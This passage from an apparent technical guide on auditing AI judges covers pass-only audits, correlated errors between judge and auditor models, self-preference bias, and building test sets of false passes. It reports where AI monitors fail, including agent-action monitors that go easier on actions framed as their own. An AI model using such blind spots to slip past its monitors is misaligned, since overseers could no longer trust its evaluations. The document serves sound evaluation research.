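The total error over the 100 runs fell by half, from 9.8 to 4.9 points, which is encouraging, but the drop comes from a small number of runs. The audit changes a score only by setting it to zero, which removes at most one point of error per run, so it must have rejected the scores of at least five sampled runs. A proportional sample would have contained three or four such runs.

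The improvement over the whole pool must also be smaller than in the sample. Even if all 143 rejections were right and each removed a full point of error, the average error over 4,096 runs could fall by at most 143/4,096, or 0.035. In the sample it fell by 0.049, so the sample overstates the benefit, either by chance or because of how the researchers selected the runs.

The catch rate is unknown because the meta-judge did not review the 3,914 judged runs that the rules left unmarked. If all 143 rejections were right, the audit caught 79 percent of the false passes if 1 percent of the unmarked runs were false passes, and 42 percent if 5 percent were. The researchers call their rules a high-recall filter (one that misses little), but confirming that would require counting the false passes among the unmarked runs, for instance in a random sample.

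Rules that look for missing work probably won't catch every wrong verdict. In one task, an agent had to choose a food using a chart of carbon emissions and prices, but it misread the chart and gave the wrong answer. If a judge passed a run like this, the rules would probably not mark it, because the run can still contain plenty of text, several tool calls and a properly saved file.

The audit was not fully blind either. According to the paper's description and algorithm, the meta-judge received the rubric, and at least one rubric contained the reference answer. The task for that rubric asked the agent to find anomalies in a table of places. The agent reported none, but the judge credited it with finding the two that the rubric named.

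The system prompt printed in the appendix lists different inputs: the task, the record of the run, the judge's score and notes, and some details about the grading. It doesn't mention the rubric or the finished files. It also has no category called "deadlock loop", the most common pattern in the results, so it may not be the exact version that produced those results.

In the table example, the meta-judge would have seen the answer even without the rubric, because the judge's notes repeated it. The same probably happened in many of the 26 cases of rubric leakage, which the prompt defines as the judge citing answer text that is absent from the record. Seeing the answer matters less for deadlock loops and pseudo-tool calls, where the meta-judge only needs to notice that the work is missing. The result is better evidence that a meta-judge can recognize undone work than that it can recognize wrong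 answers.

### Auditing only the fails

The *OmniStepBench* audit reviews only positive scores, so it can only lower a model's result. The first audit in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* reviewed only failed answers, so it could only raise a result. The judge in that audit was a program that compared answers about Indian financial regulation with reference answers. It often failed correct answers because of their form, such as "50%" where the reference had "fifty per cent". The reviewing models also saw the reference answers, so the audit was not blind, but the choice of which verdicts to review has the same consequences in a blind audit.

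The program had marked 935 answers wrong, not counting the yes-or-no questions. Of these, 61 were empty responses or technical failures and stayed marked wrong. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the other 874 and declared 685 correct. This suggested that the program was far too strict, but the pilot could not show whether it was also too lenient, because nobody had reviewed the answers it passed.

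A second reviewer, phi4-mini, then checked all 4,128 answers to the same kinds of question, including the passes. It rejected between 2.8 and 13.5 percent of each tested model's passes. Based on the published accuracies, that works out to 236 disputed passes, or about 7 percent of all passes.

These rejections changed the ranking. LLaMA-3.3-70B tied for first place with 98.0 percent when phi4-mini could only rescue failed answers, but fell to tenth with 88.7 percent when phi4-mini's rejections of passes also counted. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which the program had ranked last of twelve, tied for first under the rescue-only rule and came seventh when both kinds of correction counted. Reviewing only the failed answers would have made both models look better than reviewing all the answers did.

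Auditing every verdict revealed the disputed passes but didn't establish which of them were wrong. The human adjudication concentrated on answers where Gemini and phi4-mini disagreed, and Gemini had reviewed only fails. The adjudicator sided with phi4-mini in 43 percent of those disagreements, so phi4-mini's objections to passes need checking too.

Even auditing every verdict can miss errors that the judge and auditor share. The adjudicator also read eight answers about dates and sequences that both the program and phi4-mini had accepted, and disagreed with two of the acceptances. Eight answers are too few to estimate an error rate.

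Full coverage required 4,128 reviews instead of 874. This was affordable because phi4-mini ran on a local computer at no charge. With an expensive reviewer, checking a random sample of the passes would have revealed the same problem but corrected only the sampled cases.

### Requiring agreement before a fail

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, was getting too many false fails from its automatic evaluators. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as factual errors, excessive praise or a mishandled safety concern. Analysts read the outputs that fail and decide whether the product needs changing. A second model reviewed 140,000 fails from six months of evaluations and confirmed 6 percent of them.

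The company responded by making it harder for an output to fail. Many evaluators became panels in which the same model applies the same rubric up to five times. An output fails only if every run fails it, so the panel stops as soon as one run passes it. The team also chose a model for each evaluator and rewrote many rubrics to count only clear or pervasive problems.

Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic cases. Before the changes, the evaluators issued 4,002 fails, of which 24 were justified, a precision of 0.6 percent. Afterwards they issued 88, of which 43 were justified, a precision of 49 percent. This reduced the number of fails an analyst had to read to find a real problem from about 167 to about two.

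The panels account for only part of this gain. In an early test on three evaluators, moving from one run to three cut the number of fails by about 40 percent. Five of the final evaluators use only a single run, and Rohlfs and colleagues consider the rubric changes the main cause of the gain. They tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so precision on new material may be lower. The two precision figures also come from different procedures. People checked all 88 later fails by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones.

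To check whether such a large drop in fails meant that real problems now went unnoticed, the team built 570 synthetic examples of egregious failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the AI comments only on the writing. People confirmed that each failure was unmistakable, several model judges had to agree, and the team dropped borderline cases. After the changes, all 21 evaluators caught every example meant for them, whereas some had previously missed up to 27 percent.

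The perfect score on 12 examples is good evidence that the new evaluators still catch obvious failures, although it is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5 percent. It is little evidence about subtle failures, because the team excluded them from the set. Under the rewritten rubrics, the evaluators are supposed to pass doubtful cases, so any failures they now miss should be among the subtle ones that the set leaves out. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and say the result does not estimate how many failures the evaluators catch in general.

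A panel could miss subtle failures and still get a perfect score on obvious ones. Suppose each run has a 99 percent probability of failing an egregious output and a 70 percent probability of failing a subtly bad one. If the runs are independent and all five must fail an output for the panel to fail it, the panel fails 95 percent of the egregious outputs but only 17 percent of the subtly bad ones. Repeated runs of one model tend to agree, so the actual loss is probably smaller, but testing on egregious outputs could not reveal it.

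MagicSchool records split decisions at a lower priority, where analysts can still find some of these cases. But the panel stops as soon as one run passes the output. If the first run misses a subtle failure, no split is recorded, and analysts can't distinguish that output from one that nobody had reason to doubt.

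## Choosing the model that does the auditing

Repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same failures, and two different models can also miss the same ones. A meta-judge that shares the judge's mistakes may be accurate on most outputs and still approve most of the false passes it reviews.

### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 wrong outputs, rejects 800 and passes 200. A meta-judge that graded all 1,000 would also pass 200, so it rejects 80 percent of wrong outputs. But 140 of the outputs it would pass are among the 200 that the judge passed:

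| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta-judge would pass** | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| **Meta-judge would reject** | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An audit of passes involves only the first column, where the meta-judge rejects 60 of the judge's 200 false passes, a catch rate of 30 percent. Most of its 800 correct rejections are of outputs the judge had already rejected. If the two models erred independently, the meta-judge would miss only 40 of the 200 false passes, a catch rate of 80 percent.

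If j is the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes and b is the share that both models pass, the catch rate is 1 − b/j, which here is 1 − 0.14/0.20 = 0.30. The meta-judge's overall accuracy does not determine the catch rate. With 200 errors each, the two models could share all of them or none, so the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

A less accurate model can therefore be the better auditor. Suppose another candidate passes 300 of the 1,000 wrong outputs, but only 80 of the 200 that the judge passed. It rejects 70 percent of wrong outputs overall but catches 120 of the judge's false passes, twice as many as the first candidate.

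Two models can make the same errors because they have something in common, such as training data containing the same false fact, or because some outputs are hard for any model to judge. Suppose 800 of the wrong outputs are easy to judge and each model passes about 4 percent of them, while the other 200 are hard and each model passes about 83 percent. Even if the models err independently within each group, they will both pass about 140 outputs, as in the table. A meta-judge from another company might correct errors that come from common training, but it will not help much with hard cases unless it is more capable or has better evidence.

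### How often judges repeat one another's errors

Rao and Callison-Burch designed a study to measure how much models' errors overlap, and found that language models repeated most of the confident errors made by Jev, a cheap judge. They took 5,003 items with human labels from seven benchmarks, including learner essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and medical advice. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the items, as did two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so one might expect its mistakes to differ from a language model's.

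A repeated error, in this study, is a case where a second judge gives the same wrong answer as the first. Some repetition is unremarkable, because two strict judges will often agree on a score that is too low. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. They then took each decision model's twelve most confident errors from each of seven sets of items rated on ordered scales. Three language models judging 84 errors gives 252 verdicts:

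| Whose confident errors | Verdicts that repeated the error | Share | Share expected from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The language models also repeated more of Jev's errors than expected when all errors were counted, not just the confident ones. The excess was 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and 9 points on the essays.

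Some of these errors are debatable, however. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The human label for those items is an average of conflicting opinions, so the models may have agreed on a defensible answer. The 96 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often the judges shared a clear mistake, although they also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

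The results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, are closer to an audit because each verdict is yes or no, so a judge that doesn't repeat an error gives the right answer. The language models repeated 44.4 percent of the Decider's confident errors there, compared with the 24.8 percent expected if their errors were independent. As auditors, they would have corrected about 56 percent of the errors instead of 75 percent. These errors include false fails as well as false passes, so 56 percent is not quite a catch rate, which counts only false passes.

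Rao and Callison-Burch combined several judges by taking the median verdict, but the result was never clearly better than the most accurate single judge.

### False passes from stronger models

How well an audit works also depends on which model wrote the outputs. In Zhang's blind test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 separated small models' false passes from correct passes with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.96. Zhang then repeated the test on programs from much stronger models.

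DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro each wrote four solutions to 378 short programming tasks. Of DeepSeek's 1,512 programs, 1,442 passed the few original tests, and 217 of those failed the larger second set. MiMo had 1,285 passes, of which 175 failed the second set. Each model then read its own passing programs and estimated the probability that each one was correct. Afterwards the two models exchanged programs, and GPT-5.6 read both sets as well. The table gives the AUC for each combination, along with the result of simply ranking the programs by length:

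| Reader | Small models' programs | DeepSeek's programs | MiMo's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.894 | 0.617 | 0.591 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.96 | 0.756 | 0.744 |
| Length alone | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.655 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek and MiMo scored only 0.617 and 0.639 on their own programs, and they did no better on each other's. All four scores lie between 0.59 and 0.64, so for these two models the difficulty came from the set of programs, regardless of which model was reading them. Comparing their scores on their own programs with their scores on the small models' programs is therefore not enough to show that models cannot see their own mistakes.

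If the suspicion scores for false and correct passes follow bell curves of equal width, a reader that wrongly flags 10 percent of correct passes will catch about 69 percent of false passes at an AUC of 0.894, but only about 19 percent at 0.617. On DeepSeek's programs, the lower AUC would mean 42 caught false passes and about 122 false alarms. False passes would then make up 26 percent of the flagged passes, compared with 15 percent of all passes. Length alone did better than either DeepSeek or MiMo on nearly the same programs.

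GPT-5.6 did considerably better than both, so the results also depend on which model does the reading. Its scores come from a single session, and they may be higher because it had already seen Zhang's code repository. They were still far below the 0.96 it had reached on the small models' programs.

#### Why the same-author question is unresolved

On DeepSeek's programs, MiMo's AUC was 0.025 lower than DeepSeek's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.090 lower to 0.040 higher. On MiMo's programs, DeepSeek's AUC was 0.048 lower than MiMo's, and that interval also includes zero. The data are therefore compatible with a model being either slightly better or slightly worse than another model at judging its own programs.

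A more precise measurement might still not show whether a model is worse at reading its own programs, because the readers differ in ability. DeepSeek was the better reader of the small models' programs. Suppose it would score 0.66 on its own programs if another model had written them, but scores 0.62 because they are its own. Its score would then be close to that of a weaker reader with no such deficit, and comparing the two would not reveal the effect. Zhang therefore reports no evidence of an own-work deficit but does not rule one out.

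Adding the two differences cancels out the readers' general ability and the difficulty of each set, provided that these effects are additive. The total is −0.073, with an interval from −0.134 to −0.013, so the outside readers did slightly worse, whereas they would be expected to do better if models tended to miss their own errors. Zhang draws no conclusion from this, since a reader may do better on one set of programs for some other reason, such as familiarity with their style.

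#### Recognizing weak tasks

Even the modest scores on the stronger models' programs may not reflect an ability to find bugs. Of DeepSeek's 217 false passes, 184 came from tasks on which it had no correct passes, as did 136 of MiMo's 175. A reader can beat guessing on such data by noticing that a task is ambiguous and distrusting every program written for it. Tasks on which these two models had many false passes also tended to have many from small models, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which supports this explanation.

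Comparing programs for the same task removes this shortcut, but few tasks allow it. On the 18 tasks where DeepSeek's passing programs included both wrong and correct ones, it scored 0.685 auditing its own work. MiMo scored 0.431 on its own work across 24 such tasks, which is worse than guessing. These samples are too small to show whether either model can tell a wrong program from a correct one for the same task. An auditor that can only recognize weak tasks can help someone decide which tests to repair, but not which verdicts to reverse.

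Faulty labels may also have lowered the scores. Among the small models' programs, only about half of those that failed the second set of tests were actually wrong. If the same were true of the stronger models' programs, a reader would lose points for rightly trusting the correct ones, and a true AUC of 0.89 would be measured as about 0.70. Faulty labels could therefore explain part of the drop, but not all of the fall to 0.62.

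All of these false passes got past a test suite, not an AI judge. A test suite misses a bug when no test triggers it, but a model that reads the code may still detect the bug. An AI judge's false passes are outputs that one model has already read and accepted, so they will probably be harder for a second model to catch than a test suite's.

### Whether models favor their own outputs

A meta-judge may be auditing verdicts on outputs it wrote. If it favors its own work (self-preference), it will uphold false passes on that work. Self-preference is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better.

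Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The measure of bias is

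bias = (share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times) − (share in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own)

The second term removes the effect of habits unrelated to authorship, such as a preference for long answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1 percent of pairs, compared with 43.4 percent for other models' answers, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers, with 19.3 percent compared with 42.2 percent, a bias of −22.9 points.

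Overall, eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three had no clear bias. A model that disfavors its own answers would tend to raise false alarms rather than miss errors when auditing its own work.

Models that judged well could still be biased for or against their own answers. Of the thirteen models that could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80 percent of the time, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavored them by more than 8, and three stayed within that range. A model's result also may not carry over to its next version. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of 2.4 points, and its successor V3.2 had one of 22.6.

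These numbers depend on the paired answers being equally good. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8 percent of the time, so a model may sometimes have preferred its own answer because it was better. Some of the detailed results also look inconsistent. One Qwen model has an overall bias of 12 points, but biases of 34, 47 and 54 points on the three kinds of request that make up 86 percent of the questions. The finding that models differ in the direction of their bias is more reliable than the size of any one bias.

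Yang and colleagues also could not separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers by related models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), an earlier study, found that a model's preference for its own answers is affected by both the style of the answers and the data used in the model's later training. Related models often share both, so a preference for their answers is plausible.

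#### Studies that found little or no effect

Other evidence points away from self-preference, especially where outputs can be checked. Among the studies that Zhang summarizes, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no detectable self-preference when models judged program-verified revisions of their own drafts. Khullar and colleagues (2026) did find a bias in models that monitor an AI agent's actions. The monitors were more lenient when the layout of the conversation implied that an action was their own, but not when they were simply told it was.

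Zhang also tested the effect of such a statement by telling DeepSeek and MiMo, sometimes falsely, either that a program was their own or that another model had written it. MiMo showed no detectable reaction. When told that programs were its own, DeepSeek became somewhat harsher toward false passes among programs it had written, but more lenient toward false passes among MiMo's. The difference between the two reactions was 0.106 on the probability scale, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.178. There are two possible explanations, neither of which involves a model protecting its own work. DeepSeek may have responded to whether the claim was true, perhaps because the style was familiar, or the two sets of programs may have differed in some other way that affected its response.

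The different tasks may explain much of the conflict. When two answers about showerheads are equally good, a model can choose between them only by style, and it presumably favors a style like its own. Style matters less for a program, which either works or doesn't. Self-preference is therefore a greater worry in audits of essays, advice or explanations than in audits of code or arithmetic.

Some precautions take little effort. The audit can start in a new conversation, with the output presented as a document and not as something the meta-judge said earlier. Asking about each criterion separately may also help. Yang and colleagues had four models with a strong bias choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average. Asking the models to reason before choosing did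 not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes slightly increased it.

The meta-judge can also be the same model as the judge. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own judgments in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the ones it approved were right somewhat more often than the full set. But even if it isn't lenient toward its own verdicts, the same model will probably share more of the judge's errors than any other model would, because the same gaps in knowledge affect both readings.

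### Whether a stronger model audits better

In Zhang's experiment, the strongest reader was best on every set of programs. A more capable model can solve more of the tasks itself, which matters most when it has no answer key. But greater ability increases the catch rate only if it extends to the outputs the judge got wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by replacing each of the three language models with a more expensive one from the same company. The new models still repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's confident errors and 79.8 percent of the Decider's, compared with the 52.0 and 47.8 percent expected if their errors were independent of Jev's and the Decider's. For Google and DeepSeek, the more expensive model was also older, so the test does not isolate the effect of capability. Giving the original models more time to reason did not help with Jev's errors either; they still repeated 97.2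 percent.

More capable models may even make more similar errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If the judge is strong, a stronger meta-judge makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them may match the judge's.

#### Judging research proposals

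The link between general ability and good judgment is weaker still for outputs that can't be checked by running a program or comparing them with an agreed solution. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

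The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The scores of other researchers, who had not taken part in that discussion, were higher for the same proposal 77 percent of the time, which is the estimate of human performance.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. The others ranged from about 41 percent upward, and none was distinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing usually gives between about 40 and 60 percent agreement, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better. Its agreement rose from 48 percent at the lowest effort setting to 60 at the highest, and it was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

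A newer or generally stronger model was not necessarily a better judge of research. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, both released after Fable 5, did not do clearly better than guessing. Neither did GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6.

Part of the failure comes from models judging proposals by how well they answered the original question. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on this, yet 42 percent of the justifications for pairs that shared a question relied mainly on it. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs concerned. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. An audit prompt can reduce both problems, so the result depends on the prompt as well as the model.

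*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not the ability to detect errors, and no one knows which proposals would have led to good research. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. A poor score on *TASTE* therefore does not predict a poor catch rate on code or mathematics, but it is a reason to test a meta-judge on the kind of material it will audit, however well it does elsewhere.

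### What another model family offers

A sensible default is a meta-judge from a different model family than both the judge and the model that wrote the outputs. This rules out self-preference in the strict sense and probably reduces any preference for related models. It also makes it less likely that the judge and meta-judge learned the same mistakes from the same training data. Several companies sell capable models, so this precaution is usually easy to take.

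Choosing an auditor and a judge from different companies does not make their errors independent. The three language models that repeated Jev's errors came from three companies, none of which makes Jev. DeepSeek and MiMo also come from different companies, and each had about as much trouble detecting the other's false passes as its own.

Models with different names can also share origins. Perplexity's Decider is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and its released training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples. If a team used the Decider as judge and another GPT-5.6 model as meta-judge, the two might make some of the same judgments even though they come from different companies. The makers of many models, Jev among them, do not disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't check for such links.

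Zhang recommends combining readers likely to fail in different ways, including models from different families, models with different instructions, and people. Zhang also recommends using mechanical checks wherever possible. A program that runs the code or recalculates a total does not depend on a language model's judgment, although the program's author may have overlooked something. Errors that look plausible to every available reader will still get through, and they distort estimates based on agreement between models instead of labels.

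The most reliable way to choose is to give several candidates the same false passes and correct passes from the judge being audited, and compare what share of the false passes each one catches at the same false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rates could differ, a model that flags everything would win. The false passes have to come from this judge because another judge's mistakes may overlap differently with the candidates' own. A candidate that catches 55 percent of them is better than one that catches 40 percent at the same false-alarm rate, even if the second scores higher on every public benchmark.

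When the budget allows two meta-judges, the second should be the one that catches the most false passes the first misses, if false alarms are similar. Suppose the first catches 100 of 200 false passes. One candidate for the second catches 90, but the first already caught 80 of them, so it adds 10. Another candidate catches 60, of which 40 are new. The candidate that catches 60 is the better addition, although it is the weaker auditor on its own.

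## Building a test set of false passes

To compare candidate meta-judges, experimenters need false passes from the judge they want to audit. These are hard to collect, because a false pass looks like any other pass until somebody finds the error. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Collect outputs from the systems and tasks that the audit will cover.
2. Obtain an answer key from tests, from experts or by planting errors, and store it where the meta-judge cannot read it.
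3. Run the real judge with the model, prompt and settings it normally uses.
4. Keep the outputs that it passes.
5. Label each pass as false or correct, and record what each error is and where it occurs.
6. Hold back some of the tasks before anyone adjusts the audit prompt or its threshold.

The fourth step can leave very few false passes. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models judge 114 pairs of hardware designs, each pair containing a buggy and a correct version written to the same specification. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 30 of the buggy designs, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 4, and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted none. At Haiku's rate, collecting 100 false passes would take about 2,850 wrong outputs. Experimenters plant errors mainly because false passes are this scarce.

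The description of each error matters because a meta-judge can flag a false pass for the wrong reason. In Mahmud's study, Llama flagged 74 percent of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent. Experimenters who record the errors can also report a stricter catch rate, which counts a flag only if its explanation matches the recorded error.

Holding back whole tasks shows whether a change to the audit works beyond the cases used to develop it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded security reports on twelve invented cloud systems. One rubric revision changed no verdicts on the four systems used to check revisions, but on the other eight it cut the pass rate for correct reports from 95.8 to 70.8 percent.

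### Why the judge must have passed every case

For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical work. The benchmark's own grader detected 91 percent of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which an agent skipped a laboratory check. Only the faulty records that the grader passed belong in the test set, because the audit examines only passes.

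The researchers also examined 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. A program that checks individual steps flagged 9 of them. In each of the 9, the agent had rightly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. These natural errors resembled the planted fault that the grader always missed.

The judge should do this filtering, not a candidate meta-judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, which was useful for training, but comparing critics on these bugs would disadvantage the one used to select them.

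### Correct passes from the same tasks

A test set containing only false passes cannot distinguish a good meta-judge from one that flags everything. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark of errors planted in chains of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, but it also flagged 29.6 percent of the untouched chains. Once the researchers accounted for false alarms, o4-mini was the better judge.

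A single accuracy figure can hide the same problem. One model-written rubric in Asgari and colleagues' study caught 98.6 percent of flawed reports but passed only 5.6 percent of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89 percent on a set where nine in ten reports are flawed, and 52 percent on a balanced set. Asgari and colleagues therefore report the share of correct outputs passed and the share of flawed outputs caught separately.

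The correct passes should come from the same tasks as the false ones and resemble them in length and style. Otherwise a meta-judge can score well by flagging passes on hard tasks or long answers, as may have happened in Zhang's test on programs written by stronger models. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, applies a strict version of this matching. A judge receives a step with a planted defect and, separately, the original step, and gets credit only if it flags the defective version and not the original. One panel of judges flagged steps with conceptual defects no more often than the original steps.

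The meta-judge should see only one member of each pair at a time, because in use it will have no correct version for comparison. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes in which one fact was missing, added or altered. The best of eight basic designs scored the note with a missing fact lower than the intact version in 63 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. On single notes, it flagged 8.3 percent of those with a missing fact and 6.5 percent of the intact ones. The pair comparison suggested that the judge could notice some omissions, but it was almost useless in practice for detecting them.

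The audit may raise more false alarms on closely matched correct passes than on ordinary passes, so a separate random sample of the judge's correct passes gives a better estimate of the false-alarm rate to expect in use.

### Planted errors, tests and experts

Each source of false passes distorts the measured catch rate in its own way:

| Source | Main advantage | Effect on the measured catch rate |
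|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Experimenters know what each error is and where it is | Often too high, because the edits stand out; too low if people made them unusually subtle |
| Natural errors found by stronger tests | Many real mistakes at low cost | Too low if faulty tests mislabel correct outputs; says nothing about errors the tests miss |
| Natural errors found by experts | Covers work that no program can check | Often too high, because experts find the conspicuous errors first |

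Mahmud provides the cleanest comparison of planted and natural errors. Forty-two of the designs had both a real bug made by a language model and a planted bug that changed a single operation. The twelve reviewing models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (a catch rate of 94.4 percent) and 9 of 504 planted ones (98.2 percent), so they missed real bugs about three times as often. They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

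The gap was much larger in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated peer review. The researchers planted contradictions in AI conference papers, and their system found more than 70 percent of those that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it found 16 percent of the errors under strict matching and 26 percent under looser matching. The use of planted errors may not explain the whole drop, because the withdrawn papers were mostly about mathematics and physics, and some of the authors' explanations were too vague to match reliably.

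By contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs in their data. However, a human reviewer had already caught each of those natural bugs, so subtler ones were missing. Their result shows that people can plant errors that are hard to find, and that a test built from errors experts have already found can be easy.

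Expert labels are also expensive. For *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for errors in mathematical models of planning problems, thirteen AI systems produced 6,292 outputs. Experts labelled only the broad category of each error, because finer distinctions were hard to apply consistently and one output could contain several interacting errors. The researchers say harder problems would cost much more to label.

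A planted set can also contain the wrong mix of errors. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, which ranked the flawed note below the version without the flaw in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing. In three published audits of clinical notes written by AI, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of errors. A test set of altered facts would greatly overstate how well these judges would check such notes. The planted errors should match the mix of natural errors, and the catch rate should be reported separately for each type.

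### Checking whether the planted errors are too easy

The most direct check is to collect some natural false passes and compare the catch rates for natural and planted cases at the same false-alarm rate. Even a small natural sample is useful if it is kept separate from the planted cases. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of checks on an AI agent's planned actions, keeps them separate. Its 31 natural cases showed an effect in the same direction as the planted ones, but were too few to be conclusive.

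Other checks look for signs of editing. McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether code contained a planted bug, and small models struggled. If a simple model could recognize the edited code, a meta-judge might do the same without understanding the bug. Teo and colleagues asked people to read 50 of their planted contradictions. The raters judged that 34 percent did not fit well with the neighboring sentences, but only 8 percent sounded obviously written by AI.

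Experimenters can also use the same editing method to make harmless changes. If the meta-judge flags harmlessly edited outputs more often than untouched ones, it is partly reacting to the editing.

Each planted error also needs checking, because the edit may not have produced one. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, but only 71 of the edited notes passed their checks. Most of the others still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally. If these notes had stayed in the set, some of the apparent misses would have been correct decisions.

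A fault in preparing the data can create a convincing false result. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a program whose length limit accidentally cut deliberately wrong Turkish answers to a few words. One judge then appeared to choose the correct answer only 64 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent on an English set. The difference persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items, but disappeared after Ballı corrected the limit.

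Statistical checks had not revealed the fault, and Ballı found it only by reading the answers. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before calculating any results. If a program plants the errors, for example by replacing a number, comparing the text before and after also shows whether the edit took place.

### Mistakes that the rubric's author did not foresee

Planted errors are usually ones that somebody thought of in advance. If the same person writes the audit instructions, the meta-judge may do well only because the instructions list those errors. The security reports that Asgari and colleagues used include a separate group of errors to test for this.

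An AI agent had inspected an invented cloud system and written a report on its weaknesses. The judge compared the report with an inventory of the system and answered a rubric of yes-or-no checks, and the report had to pass every one. The set contained 36 correct reports and 72 flawed ones. Of the flawed reports, 60 had planted flaws, such as an invented finding or an overstated risk. The other 12 were "unplanned misses". The researchers made these by taking a correct report and adding to the inventory another real weakness that the report didn't mention. The models and people who wrote or revised the rubrics never saw the longer inventories.

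| Rubric | Correct reports passed | All flawed reports caught | Unplanned misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Written by a model, then revised using labelled examples | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| The revised rubric after four rounds of review by a model | 80.6% | 84.7% | 8.3% |

All three rubrics caught all 60 reports with planted flaws, so a test without the unplanned misses would have given each a perfect catch rate. The hand-written rubric caught none of the unplanned misses. The rubric revised with labelled examples caught them because it included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. When a model reviewed that rubric without labels, it deleted this question in nearly every case, calling it vague in one note. The rubric caught 8.3 percent of the unplanned misses after the first run of this review and 25 percent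 after the second.

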